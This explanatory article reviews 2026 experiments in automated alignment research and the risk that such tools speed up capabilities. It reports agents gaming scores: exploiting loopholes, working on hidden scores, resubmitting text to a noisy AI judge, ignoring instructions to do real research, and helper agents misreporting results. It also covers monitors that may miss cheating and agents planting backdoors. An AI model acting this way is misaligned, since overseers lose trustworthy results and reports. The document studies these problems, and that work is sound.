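Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its commercial models. The score rose by half a point, which could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached 0.78 in the main experiment, so Anthropic may never have tested the best method at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting Sonnet's own opinion of each reply was too crude,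 and that a richer one might work. They also acknowledge another possible explanation, that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

The agents sometimes found ways to score well that had nothing to do with learning from the teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours.

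### The August 2026 experiment

The later experiment asked agents to fix faults that a model in public use might plausibly have. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten of them. Deception, power seeking, social bias and violation of privacy need little explanation. The others were:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
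- jailbreaks, where a user disguises a harmful request so that the model complies
- prompt injection, where the model obeys an instruction hidden in a document or web page it is reading
- hallucination, here meaning claims that the source text doesn't support
- reward hacking, or meeting the letter of a goal in a way the user didn't want
- concealing uncertainty, or answering confidently without knowing

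For each failure, the agents worked on an open model that clearly showed it. These models were tiny by current standards, with between 2 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

1. Four "librarian" agents searched the literature on the failure and wrote a shared survey, with a recipe for reproducing each published method.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 started work in parallel. Each one read the survey and the results so far, searched the web and ranked a few possible methods.
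3. The agent wrote up its first choice as a short paper. It did this before it had any results and couldn't edit the paper afterwards, so it couldn't invent a justification to fit the outcome.
4. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected any method that trained on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the short paper described the code accurately.
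5. The approved program trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single processor.
6. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the score and code to the shared forum.
7. The agent started again with an empty conversation, and relied on a notes file to remember what it had tried.

A run ended after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stopped improving.

The agents tried to raise their scores on three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new method had closed:

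closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on another. The ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)<sup>1/3</sup> = 0.4,

or 40%. If a method fails to improve even one benchmark, its total is zero. An agent therefore can't do well by working on the easiest test and ignoring the others.

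### How much the failures shrank

The agents improved the combined score on all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% of the gap.

A high score on benchmarks that an agent has been trying to raise isn't enough to show that the model behaves better. Chen and colleagues therefore hid one more benchmark for each failure from the agents, on an account that only the scoring program could read. The top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose one method per failure for further tests. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

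The last test was a set of Petri audits, which no one had used to select anything. The chosen methods did better than no training for almost every type of failure and conversation length, but the size of the gain varied a lot. Petri's judge rated each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10 by the worst behaviour in it. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, according to Anthropic's full report. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, although the agents had closed over 80% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the winner, so much of the agents' later progress on the benchmarks may have made little difference to how the model behaved in new situations.

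Having several benchmarks was essential. In one extra run, the agents could see only one of the three prompt-injection benchmarks. They closed 70.9% of its gap, but the same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on another and made the model worse on the third (−11.9%). Extra runs on jailbreaks gave similar results. A future automated researcher will probably need a varied set of tests for each failure, because a method developed against a single good test can make the model worse on others.

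### What the capability check missed

A model that refuses every request won't help criminals, but it is useless to everyone else. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether each trained model had kept its general knowledge, skill at school mathematics and ability to follow detailed instructions. They rejected a method only if scores fell by more than chance would explain. On that basis, Anthropic's summary reports that the fixes didn't degrade capabilities.

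The full report is less reassuring. The tests had 200 or 300 questions each, so the check could usually detect only falls of more than 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell for all ten of the chosen methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The reward-hacking fix lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. General knowledge was unchanged or higher in eight cases. The check could rule out a collapse, but a company would count a ten-point fall in its product's instruction-following as damage.

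In a larger trial, twelve agents spent a week improving one model on ten safety measures at once, with Petri as the scorer. This time the researchers also checked for needless refusals. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed all the checks scored 21.6 out of 100. The best rejected method scored 48.0, but it had made the model refuse harmless requests. Without the refusal check, the agents would have appeared more than twice as successful. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 led to needless refusals.

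### Agents against 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each had already published on at least one of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours to describe a training method. The researchers carried out the ideas as written. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

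People couldn't see how their idea had scored and try again, which is mainly what the agents did. This matters more under a geometric mean, because an otherwise good idea scores zero if it lets one benchmark slip. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or failed the capability check. A researcher who had seen the results might have fixed such a problem in an afternoon. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

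The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points above the true value.

In Anthropic's summary of the deception results, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, compared with an average of 20% for the human proposals. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and both used the same central idea of training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave when asked neutrally.

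The agents mostly refined ideas that people had already published. Of their proposals for reducing sycophancy, 98% used the known technique of training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues also tried two runs in which an AI judge accepted only ideas it found surprising. In Petri audits, the more original method was much safer than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

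The agents were cheaper than people, however, costing about $4 an hour in model use, while the people were paid $150 an hour. A person spending eight hours on one idea cost up to $1,200, while five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the processors. For that price, agents can try and rank 150 methods before a team decides which deserve more work. Chen and colleagues recommend that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then improve those methods.

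Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents benefit from a human idea at the start. They gave 30 runs one of the human proposals to develop and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. They suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. This applies only to choosing a starting method, because all the runs had the same survey of human research, and people had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules.

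### Which parts of the setup helped

Starting directions seemed to matter a lot in the April experiment. Each of the nine agents had a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking inside the model or changing the weight of different examples. When the researchers left out the suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached a PGR less than three times the human score of 0.23. In August, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on jailbreaks, with seven runs for each arrangement. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference to the final score, and the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. The August result comes from more runs, but the tasks differ, so diverse starting points may still help on some problems.

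Wen and colleagues also found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow of proposing an idea, planning it, writing the code and then testing it. Without the workflow, agents ran small experiments to check an idea before committing to it. This finding came from trial runs during development rather than a controlled comparison, but it agrees with the evidence that scaffolds which prescribe steps are not worth building.

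For the August experiment, Anthropic removed parts of the setup and ran the sycophancy task again.

| Shared forum | Literature review | Internet | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 17.1% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 29.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 20.7% |

Removing the forum lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%. With the internet switched off, removing the literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. These results call for caution because each score comes from a single run, and Anthropic reports that repeating the same setup can change the score by more than the differences between them. The agents also scored 6 points higher without the internet than with it. That difference is about as large as the drop from removing the forum, and it is hard to see why web access would hurt.

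Restricting the training methods agents could use had a much larger effect. When the agents could only use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, they closed at most 6% of the sycophancy gap. When they could also train a model to match the outputs of an improved copy of itself, they closed 18.7%. With no restriction, they closed 26.4%. These were also single runs, but they suggest that agents need the freedom to change how a model learns, and that a shared forum or web search can't replace that freedom.

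### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of these runs, a strong model repaired much weaker ones. Leike's original plan requires an AI to help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through some, but not most, of its alignment training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

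Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together and could only write training data, not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of data. The best had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and raised the early version's Petri score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. The comparison favours the agent, because the normal procedure has to prepare a model for everything its users might do, while Sonnet 5 only had to improve ten kinds of behaviour. The agent also used Petri scores to choose its data, and the 65% is itself a Petri score. In the main experiment, Petri was used only at the end. Chen and colleagues say the result doesn't apply directly to overall alignment. They also didn't test whether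 any of the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which companies use to make models more capable.

The trial still makes one step of the plan more plausible. A model found useful training data for its slightly stronger successor, quickly and with little human help. The trial doesn't show that the weaker model could tell whether its successor was hiding something, and the chain of agents that Bowkis and colleagues describe depends on that ability.

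### Agents that chase the score

Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. They reported none of those 39 methods. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor ran on the same model as the agents and would have missed any cheating it didn't recognise. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8's written reasoning still tends to show plans to cheat. The reasoning of future models may not show such plans.

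Both experiments come from a company that was testing its own products. The code is public, but no independent group seems to have published a replication. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has run similar experiments on its own set of problems. Four to six Claude agents worked on a task, usually for about 16 hours, and submitted a couple of hundred findings. A hidden test scored each finding, and the agents could see a leaderboard and read each other's work.

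Arcadia's team also checked on the agents during a run by copying an agent's conversation and asking the copy what it was trying to do. Another model then judged how well the answer and the agent's behaviour matched what the researcher wanted. An agent could lie when asked, but the team found the method surprisingly effective.

In one case study, agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts without making it incoherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. Checks showed that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor, another had started working directly on the hidden score, and a third had submitted more than ten near-identical entries, hoping one would score well by luck. The run was still useful overall, but a researcher who expects good work will probably ask an AI to look for good work in the logs, and miss behavior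 like this.

In another task, the agents had to give a model a backdoor (a behaviour set off by a hidden trigger) that would survive further training. They reached the maximum leaderboard score almost at once, then invented harder tests and used those to improve their methods. Arcadia's team considers this by far its most successful run, and a repeat with one agent fewer went much the same way. The team attributes the success to the agents being able to pursue the purpose of the task once they could no longer raise their score. However, the agents' reports became so full of private jargon that the team struggled to verify what they had done.

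The last task had no objective measure. The agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers had absorbed Claude's opinions, and an AI judge scored the drafts. The agents noticed that the judge's scores varied by chance, so they kept resubmitting the same text, and after about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed. When the researchers told them to do proper research, they mostly kept following the original instruction to maximise the score. A repeat with a different model ended similarly. One agent that restarted with an empty conversation began to gather real data from a discussion forum, but it went back to chasing the score as soon as it lost first place.

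Arcadia's team notes that it had set the blog post's conclusion in advance, which may have led the agents to infer that misbehaving or misrepresenting results was acceptable. Three tasks are also too few to measure how common such behaviour is. Still, the results suggest that the low rate of cheating in Anthropic's August experiment depends on the task. Anthropic used hidden tests and objective scorers, which gave its agents fewer chances to benefit from a lucky or superficial submission than Arcadia's agents had with an AI judge.

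### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that weren't public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments, and had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

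One paper was about how the personas that a language model can adopt are structured and how to control them, a topic close to alignment research. Two of its authors, from the UK AI Security Institute, helped set up the test and review the agent's work. The other paper was about a way to detect when new data no longer resembles the data that a model for tabular data was built for. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the agents' papers received 2 and 1.

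The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors were also impressed by the literature reviews, and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

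The agents then gave up on good hypotheses too soon. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, the agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours after small tests, and concluded that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had more than 100 hours left when it stopped looking for new approaches.

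Each of the two agents could ask an AI reviewer for an opinion, and over fifteen rounds the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts made later, but it listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

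This limits Anthropic's suggestion, made after its April experiment, that agents may lack research taste (the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing) but might compensate by trying a great many ideas. That works when there is a score to show which attempts succeeded. The agents in this study also ran many experiments, but they had no score to rank them and were bad at judging which ones mattered.

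Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results to get a better review. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents did misreport results five times, but the main agent noticed each time. The contrast with Arcadia's blog post may be due to the leaderboard, which gave Arcadia's agents something to win by resubmitting. It could also be due to the instructions, since Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work.

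Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. The original authors had spent months on their work and used far more computing power, so the test doesn't show that a person would have done better in six days. Some leading members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. However, the grades weren't close, and the team published the reviews and logs.

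A poor scaffold could also have caused the failures, so the team gave the question about detecting changed data to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding agent. This agent found a realistic dataset, which the Opus agent had mostly done without, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, before properly testing its best idea. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. They had also wanted to use Anthropic's Fable 5, but Anthropic has deliberately limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research.

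## How an alignment tool can speed up capabilities research

Very little in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment was specific to alignment, so a team could get a tool for capabilities research by replacing the deception tests with programming tests. An alignment project's spillover is how much it speeds up capabilities. Some writers call this a capabilities externality. Whether a project does more good than harm depends on how large the spillover is, how much the project helps alignment, and how much work remains in both alignment and capabilities.

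### What "dual-use" means

Outside AI alignment, a technology is dual-use if people can use it for good or for harm. The standard example is nuclear technology, which can produce electricity or bombs. Its dual use is clear from the technology alone.

Alignment researchers usually mean that a piece of work helps both alignment research and capabilities research, as Charlie Steiner does in *Take 2*.

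In 2023 Steiner proposed another sense of "dual-use". He pictures research as a technology tree, like those in strategy games, where each discovery brings others within reach. Far along the tree are superintelligent systems, some with good motives and some with bad ones. A technology is "good" if getting it today without having to develop it would raise the chance that people reach a good system before a bad one, and "bad" if it would lower that chance. A technology is dual-use if it is an important step towards both good and bad technologies.

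By this definition, a technology's classification depends on what other researchers have already found and what they will do next, so nobody can classify it by looking at it alone. Work that makes existing products 5% better helps companies but may not lead to anything new. Steiner worries more about alignment work that unlocks an ability nobody had before.

He also thinks some alignment work is safer to share than other work. A method that gets a model to do what people want has commercial value because it succeeds as alignment research. If the method is clever enough to make dangerous AI feasible, it is presumably clever enough to help build good AI too. Work on an intermediate step is riskier to share. For example, if an alignment plan requires models that cope well with unusual inputs, another team could use that part to make its models more capable and ignore the rest of the plan.

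*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short online post, argues that people should compare how much an alignment technique speeds up powerful AI with how much it improves the chance of a good outcome, rather than treat dual use as a yes-or-no property. Most practical alignment techniques do somewhat of both. A collection of deceptive transcripts and a faster training algorithm, for example, might each help both alignment and capabilities research, but in very different proportions.

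The post also describes how researchers in AI companies can end up with poor ratios. They look for a project that helps alignment much more than capabilities, don't find one, and settle for something just good enough to defend to their acquaintances. According to the post, researchers with many ideas should do better than those devoted to one big idea, because they can drop the bad ones.

### How the help spreads

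Most simply, capabilities researchers can use an alignment tool to work faster. Inside an AI company, the tool doesn't have to leak first, since alignment and capabilities researchers have the same employer. Alignment can also become part of a more capable system. AutoGPT, a program from 2023, split a goal into smaller tasks and passed them to a GPT model. It depended on the model doing each task as instructed, which is partly a product of alignment research.

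Other people can also copy a method without having the tool. Some methods are very easy to copy, such as prompting a model to reason step by step. Others need the published code, which Anthropic has released for both of its experiments. Insights spread in the same way. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that researchers have to understand an AI better before they can aim it at the right goals, and that along the way they will notice flaws in its design that they can fix to make it more capable. The essay guesses that the first big gains in capabilities would come before those in alignment.

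Sometimes researchers can reproduce a capability after learning only that it is possible. In 2022 OpenAI released a feature that let its models insert text into the middle of a document, when such models normally only continued from the end. OpenAI didn't explain how it worked, but people building language-model tools for alignment researchers used the announcement to work out a way of doing it themselves. One of them concluded that an alignment team could give away a new capability just by reporting success.

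An announcement like this changes which projects look worthwhile, even though it contains no technical detail. Suppose a feature would take 10 weeks to develop and would be worth 50 weeks of work if it succeeded. A team that gives it a 10% chance of success expects a return of 5 weeks and doesn't start. After a competitor announces success, the team might raise its estimate to 90%, for an expected return of 45 weeks, well above the 10 weeks of work.

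Lastly, alignment work can attract money and talent to capabilities research. If alignment work makes large models more useful, companies can earn more from them and have a stronger reason to build larger ones. Talk about the dangers of very powerful AI may also have inspired some people to try to build it. This effect is harder to measure than the others because investors and new employees usually have several reasons for entering a field.

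Keeping a tool private prevents outsiders from using it directly and makes the method harder to copy. But people can still learn that the tool works if the builder announces the result, and they can still invest in a product that depends on it.

### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main historical example in this debate. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

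Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano worked on RLHF for the sake of alignment, before companies had much commercial interest in it. In early 2022 OpenAI applied it to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

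This history supports both sides of the dispute. RLHF did what its inventors intended, and it also made language models much easier to sell. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* counts it as both an alignment technique and a capabilities technique, and criticises it for providing too little alignment for the acceleration it caused. RLHF helps a lot with the alignment a commercial product needs but, according to the post, much less with preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone.

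Steiner is more sympathetic. He accepts that RLHF may have hastened superintelligent AI indirectly through OpenAI's products, but notes that most people want it for its original purpose, getting complicated human preferences into an AI. Because alignment researchers took powerful AI seriously early, they could also study RLHF before it became profitable.

A reader of Steiner's argument questioned whether RLHF's inventors had made much difference. A chatbot that ignores what its owner wants isn't profitable, so companies would have had good reason to develop something similar. If that would have taken them six more months, RLHF research brought ChatGPT and its rivals forward by six months at most. But the benefit is limited too, because the world would have had the alignment technique six months later anyway. Nobody can know how long the delay would have been, and estimates of the net effect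 depend heavily on it.

### A race between two clocks

Whether a project is worthwhile depends on how much work each field has left, as well as on the ratio of benefit to harm. Suppose, in a simple model with invented numbers, that at today's pace alignment needs 10 more years and dangerous capabilities are 8 years away. Speeding up a field by a fraction *s* divides its remaining time by 1 + *s*, so a tool that gives a 50% speed-up reduces 10 years to 10 / 1.5, or about 6.7.

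| Alignment speed-up | Capabilities speed-up | Alignment ready in | Dangerous capability in | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 years | 8 years | Dangerous capability |
| 50% | 10% | 6.7 years | 7.3 years | Alignment |
| 50% | 20% | 6.7 years | 6.7 years | Neither |
| 50% | 50% | 6.7 years | 5.3 years | Dangerous capability |
| 10% | 2% | 9.1 years | 7.8 years | Dangerous capability |

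With an alignment speed-up of *a* and a capabilities speed-up of *c*, alignment comes first if

(1 + *a*) / (1 + *c*) > 10 / 8 = 1.25.

If a tool speeds up alignment by 50%, alignment will be ready by the time dangerous capability arrives only if the tool speeds up capabilities by no more than 20%. If it speeds up both fields by 50%, dangerous capability still arrives first. The gap shrinks from 2 years to 1.3, but the danger arrives almost three years sooner, which leaves less time for everything the tool doesn't speed up, such as passing laws.

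The table also shows that a favorable ratio is not enough. The tools in the second and last rows both help alignment five times as much as capabilities, but the last tool's effect is too small to change the order. Three such tools would be just enough if their effects multiplied.

The model leaves out the time it takes to build the tool. If the tool in the table's second row took three years to build, alignment would be ready after 7.7 years and dangerous capability would arrive after 7.5, so the tool would come too late. The model also treats the clocks as independent, although better AI models can do more alignment research and better-aligned models are more useful in capabilities research. Finally, it assumes that time saved now is still saved at the end, which may be wrong if something else later limits progress.

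A more basic problem is that people may have to solve alignment more than once. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note written for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that what matters is whether people solve alignment for a given level of capability before AI models reach that level. On this view, solving it in time for one level doesn't guarantee solving it in time for the next. Nobody knows the true values of the 10 and the 8 either. The model is still useful because it shows what someone has to believe to think a dual-use tool will help.

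### Why capabilities results are easier to check

The same tool may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. The agents in Anthropic's experiments did well when a computer could score their work, and capabilities researchers have more goals of that kind than alignment researchers do.

Griffin explains the difference as a trade-off between feedback that is safe and feedback that is direct. Giving a new drug to a patient tests directly whether it works, but a failure may kill the patient. Testing the drug in a dish is safe but less informative. Someone training an AI to make money can move between these extremes in stages, having it manage a pretend portfolio, then a real one, and eventually a company. The risk grows at each stage, but a loss is usually survivable and the profit is easy to measure. Even the answer to a vague question, such as whether a research idea is good,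 eventually shows up in a benchmark score.

Alignment researchers may have nothing comparable. They can't release a superintelligence to see whether it causes a catastrophe, and training an AI to win reviewers' approval may only teach it to look good. Griffin says that automating capabilities research isn't safe overall, because it can still produce a misaligned AI, but that the feedback guiding the research doesn't itself cause the danger.

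Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), offers a more detailed picture. He sorts research by the way people judge its results:

- **"Number go up."** People check whether a clear measurement has improved. Capabilities research has many of these, such as how well a model predicts text. Alignment research has some too, such as the rate of sycophancy.
- **"Normal science."** People rely on experiments, predictions and mathematics. They have to interpret the evidence, but new evidence can correct them. Parts of capabilities research work like this, and so does much of alignment research.
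- **"Conceptual research."** People can only think and argue. Philosophy and forecasts of the distant future are like this, and so are some parts of alignment research, such as defining what an agent is or judging an overall safety strategy.

Carlsmith's categories depend on how people can check an idea, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith wouldn't call it conceptual research because other physicists could test its predictions. He is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that resembles normal science. Researchers can look inside a model, change it and rerun an experiment within hours, which biologists can rarely do with a brain. He is more worried about conceptual alignment research because people have a poor record of settling conceptual disagreements.

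Capabilities researchers also have trouble checking AI work. Models cheat on programming tasks, and a flattering model might approve a company's bad research plan. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, because these problems slow down capabilities research too and companies have strong financial reasons to solve them. But an alignment team that wrongly declares a model safe may not get to try again, as a capabilities team can after a failed training run. The commercial solutions might also arrive too late, or work only for models that are already dangerous.

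One commenter on the essay thought even this limited reassurance was unjustified. A company can train an AI on tasks that nobody knows how to evaluate step by step, as long as somebody can recognise the final result. For example, the company could give the AI $100,000 and promise a reward if the account reaches $1 billion. It would then delay the reward for a year while lawyers and accountants looked for illegal conduct. Carlsmith had argued that such long tasks provide too little training data, but the commenter replied that people reached the Moon without practising on earlier Moon landings. The same method can't be relied on for alignment, because after an AI takeover there might be nobody able to withhold the reward.

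Another commenter pointed out that a person can usually confirm a gap that an AI reviewer finds in an argument, but if the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the person can't tell whether the argument is complete. Carlsmith answered that capabilities researchers have a similar problem, since they can test a design an AI proposes but don't know what better designs it failed to propose. Missing something seems more serious in a safety review, which may then approve a dangerous model, than in capabilities research, where the company ends up with a slower product.

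One commenter argued that, at the largest scale, people can judge capabilities by AI revenue or the world's production of chips and electricity, but have only fallible human judgement for alignment. Capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to automate. If so, no amount of effort on automated alignment can remove the difference. The commenter concluded that society needs laws and norms to slow capabilities research. Carlsmith basically agreed. He thinks it very possible that capabilities research is easier to automate, and considers restraint extremely important even if automated alignment succeeds.

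### Adding up the evidence

Bowkis and colleagues also point out that an alignment team has to combine many indirect results into one judgement about whether a model is safe, and that those results may all be wrong for the same reason. Capabilities researchers mostly avoid this difficulty because they can measure the finished model.

For example, suppose ten papers each give evidence that a model isn't scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is

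0.2<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. But if all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail together is 20%. Every paper might describe its own uncertainty correctly, and a reader who treated them as independent would still be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make this worse, because copies of the same model share their training and therefore many of their mistakes.

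Agents can also make mistakes that human reviewers don't expect. An agent might do something a human researcher probably wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under study that it is being tested. In other sciences, later work tends to correct such errors. For example, experiments eventually persuaded physicists that light isn't carried by a substance called the ether. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* makes the related point that people might succeed or fail at reducing the danger from AI without being able to tell which.

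These arguments are strongest for the final judgement that a powerful model is safe, and much weaker for tools such as the Petri audits, whose scores people can compare with the transcripts. Griffin says the main open question is how much today's measurable alignment work teaches us about superhuman models. If it teaches a lot, alignment researchers have many useful targets that agents can pursue safely. A reader of Griffin's note was encouraged by how gradual AI progress has been, since small steps between models make lessons from one more likely to apply to the next.

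### Reasons to try anyway

Carlsmith still wants people to try extremely hard to automate alignment research. He is most afraid of a future in which AI does capabilities research at great speed while alignment research still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. Unless the alignment problem turns out to be easy, those people would run out of time. He thinks it would be unwise to count instead on an easy problem, slow progress, a long negotiated global pause, or copying human minds onto computers and having the copies do the research.

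To address the problem of conceptual research, he also suggests that agents could first do a lot of experimental alignment research, including on better ways to check AI work. For instance, researchers could choose a subject where they already know the right answers and test which methods of AI-assisted review recover them. They could also train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1, check that its skill carries over to difficulty 2, and use this to estimate how well it does at difficulty 3, where they can't check the answers.

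A commenter objected that the physics test can't distinguish a model that has learned to be right from one that has learned to look right to people. Both would do well at difficulties 1 and 2, where people are good judges, and would differ only at difficulty 3. Carlsmith's proposal doesn't remove this problem, although tests with known but hidden answers could reveal part of it.

On spillover, he replies that people can prepare to use AI for safety without making AI more capable any sooner. He also thinks it will often be worth bringing forward applications that are especially helpful for safety, particularly if they overlap little with capabilities research. His broadest argument is that companies already spend so much on capabilities that a safety project adds relatively little to them, and a meaningful safety benefit can easily outweigh that addition.

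Steiner argued in 2023 that safety researchers can't assume their project is too small a share of AI research to affect capabilities. Although perhaps 300,000 people worked in AI and only 300 in alignment, individual specialties were much smaller. About 50 papers on robustness in deep learning appeared in 2022 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, so one good paper would be about a fiftieth of that specialty's output there. Alignment researchers also choose problems that matter for very powerful AI and that most AI researchers ignore. Steiner guessed that as few as ten people might effectively be working on the same problems.

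Much more money and many more people have gone into advanced AI since then, so ten is probably too low for most topics today. His method is still better than comparing a project with the whole industry. A new way of organising research agents competes with the work of the few teams that build such agents and could matter a good deal to them, though another alignment dataset probably wouldn't.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

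AI companies already know that AI can help with research, so they don't need an alignment project to show them. Anthropic rates 26% of its own AI research and development as mostly done by Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint there. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process leaves the next slowest part as the constraint.

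A company that already has good coding agents gains little from another one. It would gain more from a tool that helps people check an agent's work quickly and reliably, because checking now limits its progress. Alignment researchers want the same tool to supervise models that are smarter than they are. Carlsmith accepts that such supervision methods are also central to capabilities research. So one of the most valuable kinds of alignment tool may also have an unusually large spillover into capabilities.

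Estimates of how much AI speeds up research remain uncertain. METR, a group that tests AI models, assesses an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The review cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys, and criticises Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. It covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not Anthropic's newer ones.

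In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when such a speed-up would keep itself going. Their basic measure is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. As a rough indication, the training needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

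Greater efficiency affects the pace of further improvement in two ways. It can make the next improvement easier or harder to find. It also produces more capable models, which help with the search. Cunningham and colleagues describe each effect by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

total = (efficiency → improvement) + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → improvement)

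Here "improvement" means the rate at which researchers raise efficiency. Without more people or computing power, progress accelerates if the total is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1.

If the three elasticities were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the total would be 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, and the acceleration wouldn't sustain itself. If a better research scaffold doubled the last elasticity to 1.6, the total would be 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.1, which would be enough to sustain it. These numbers are invented, and no scaffold is known to have such a large effect. But a tool's total effect could be larger than its immediate speed-up if it made research progress more responsive to each improvement in the models.

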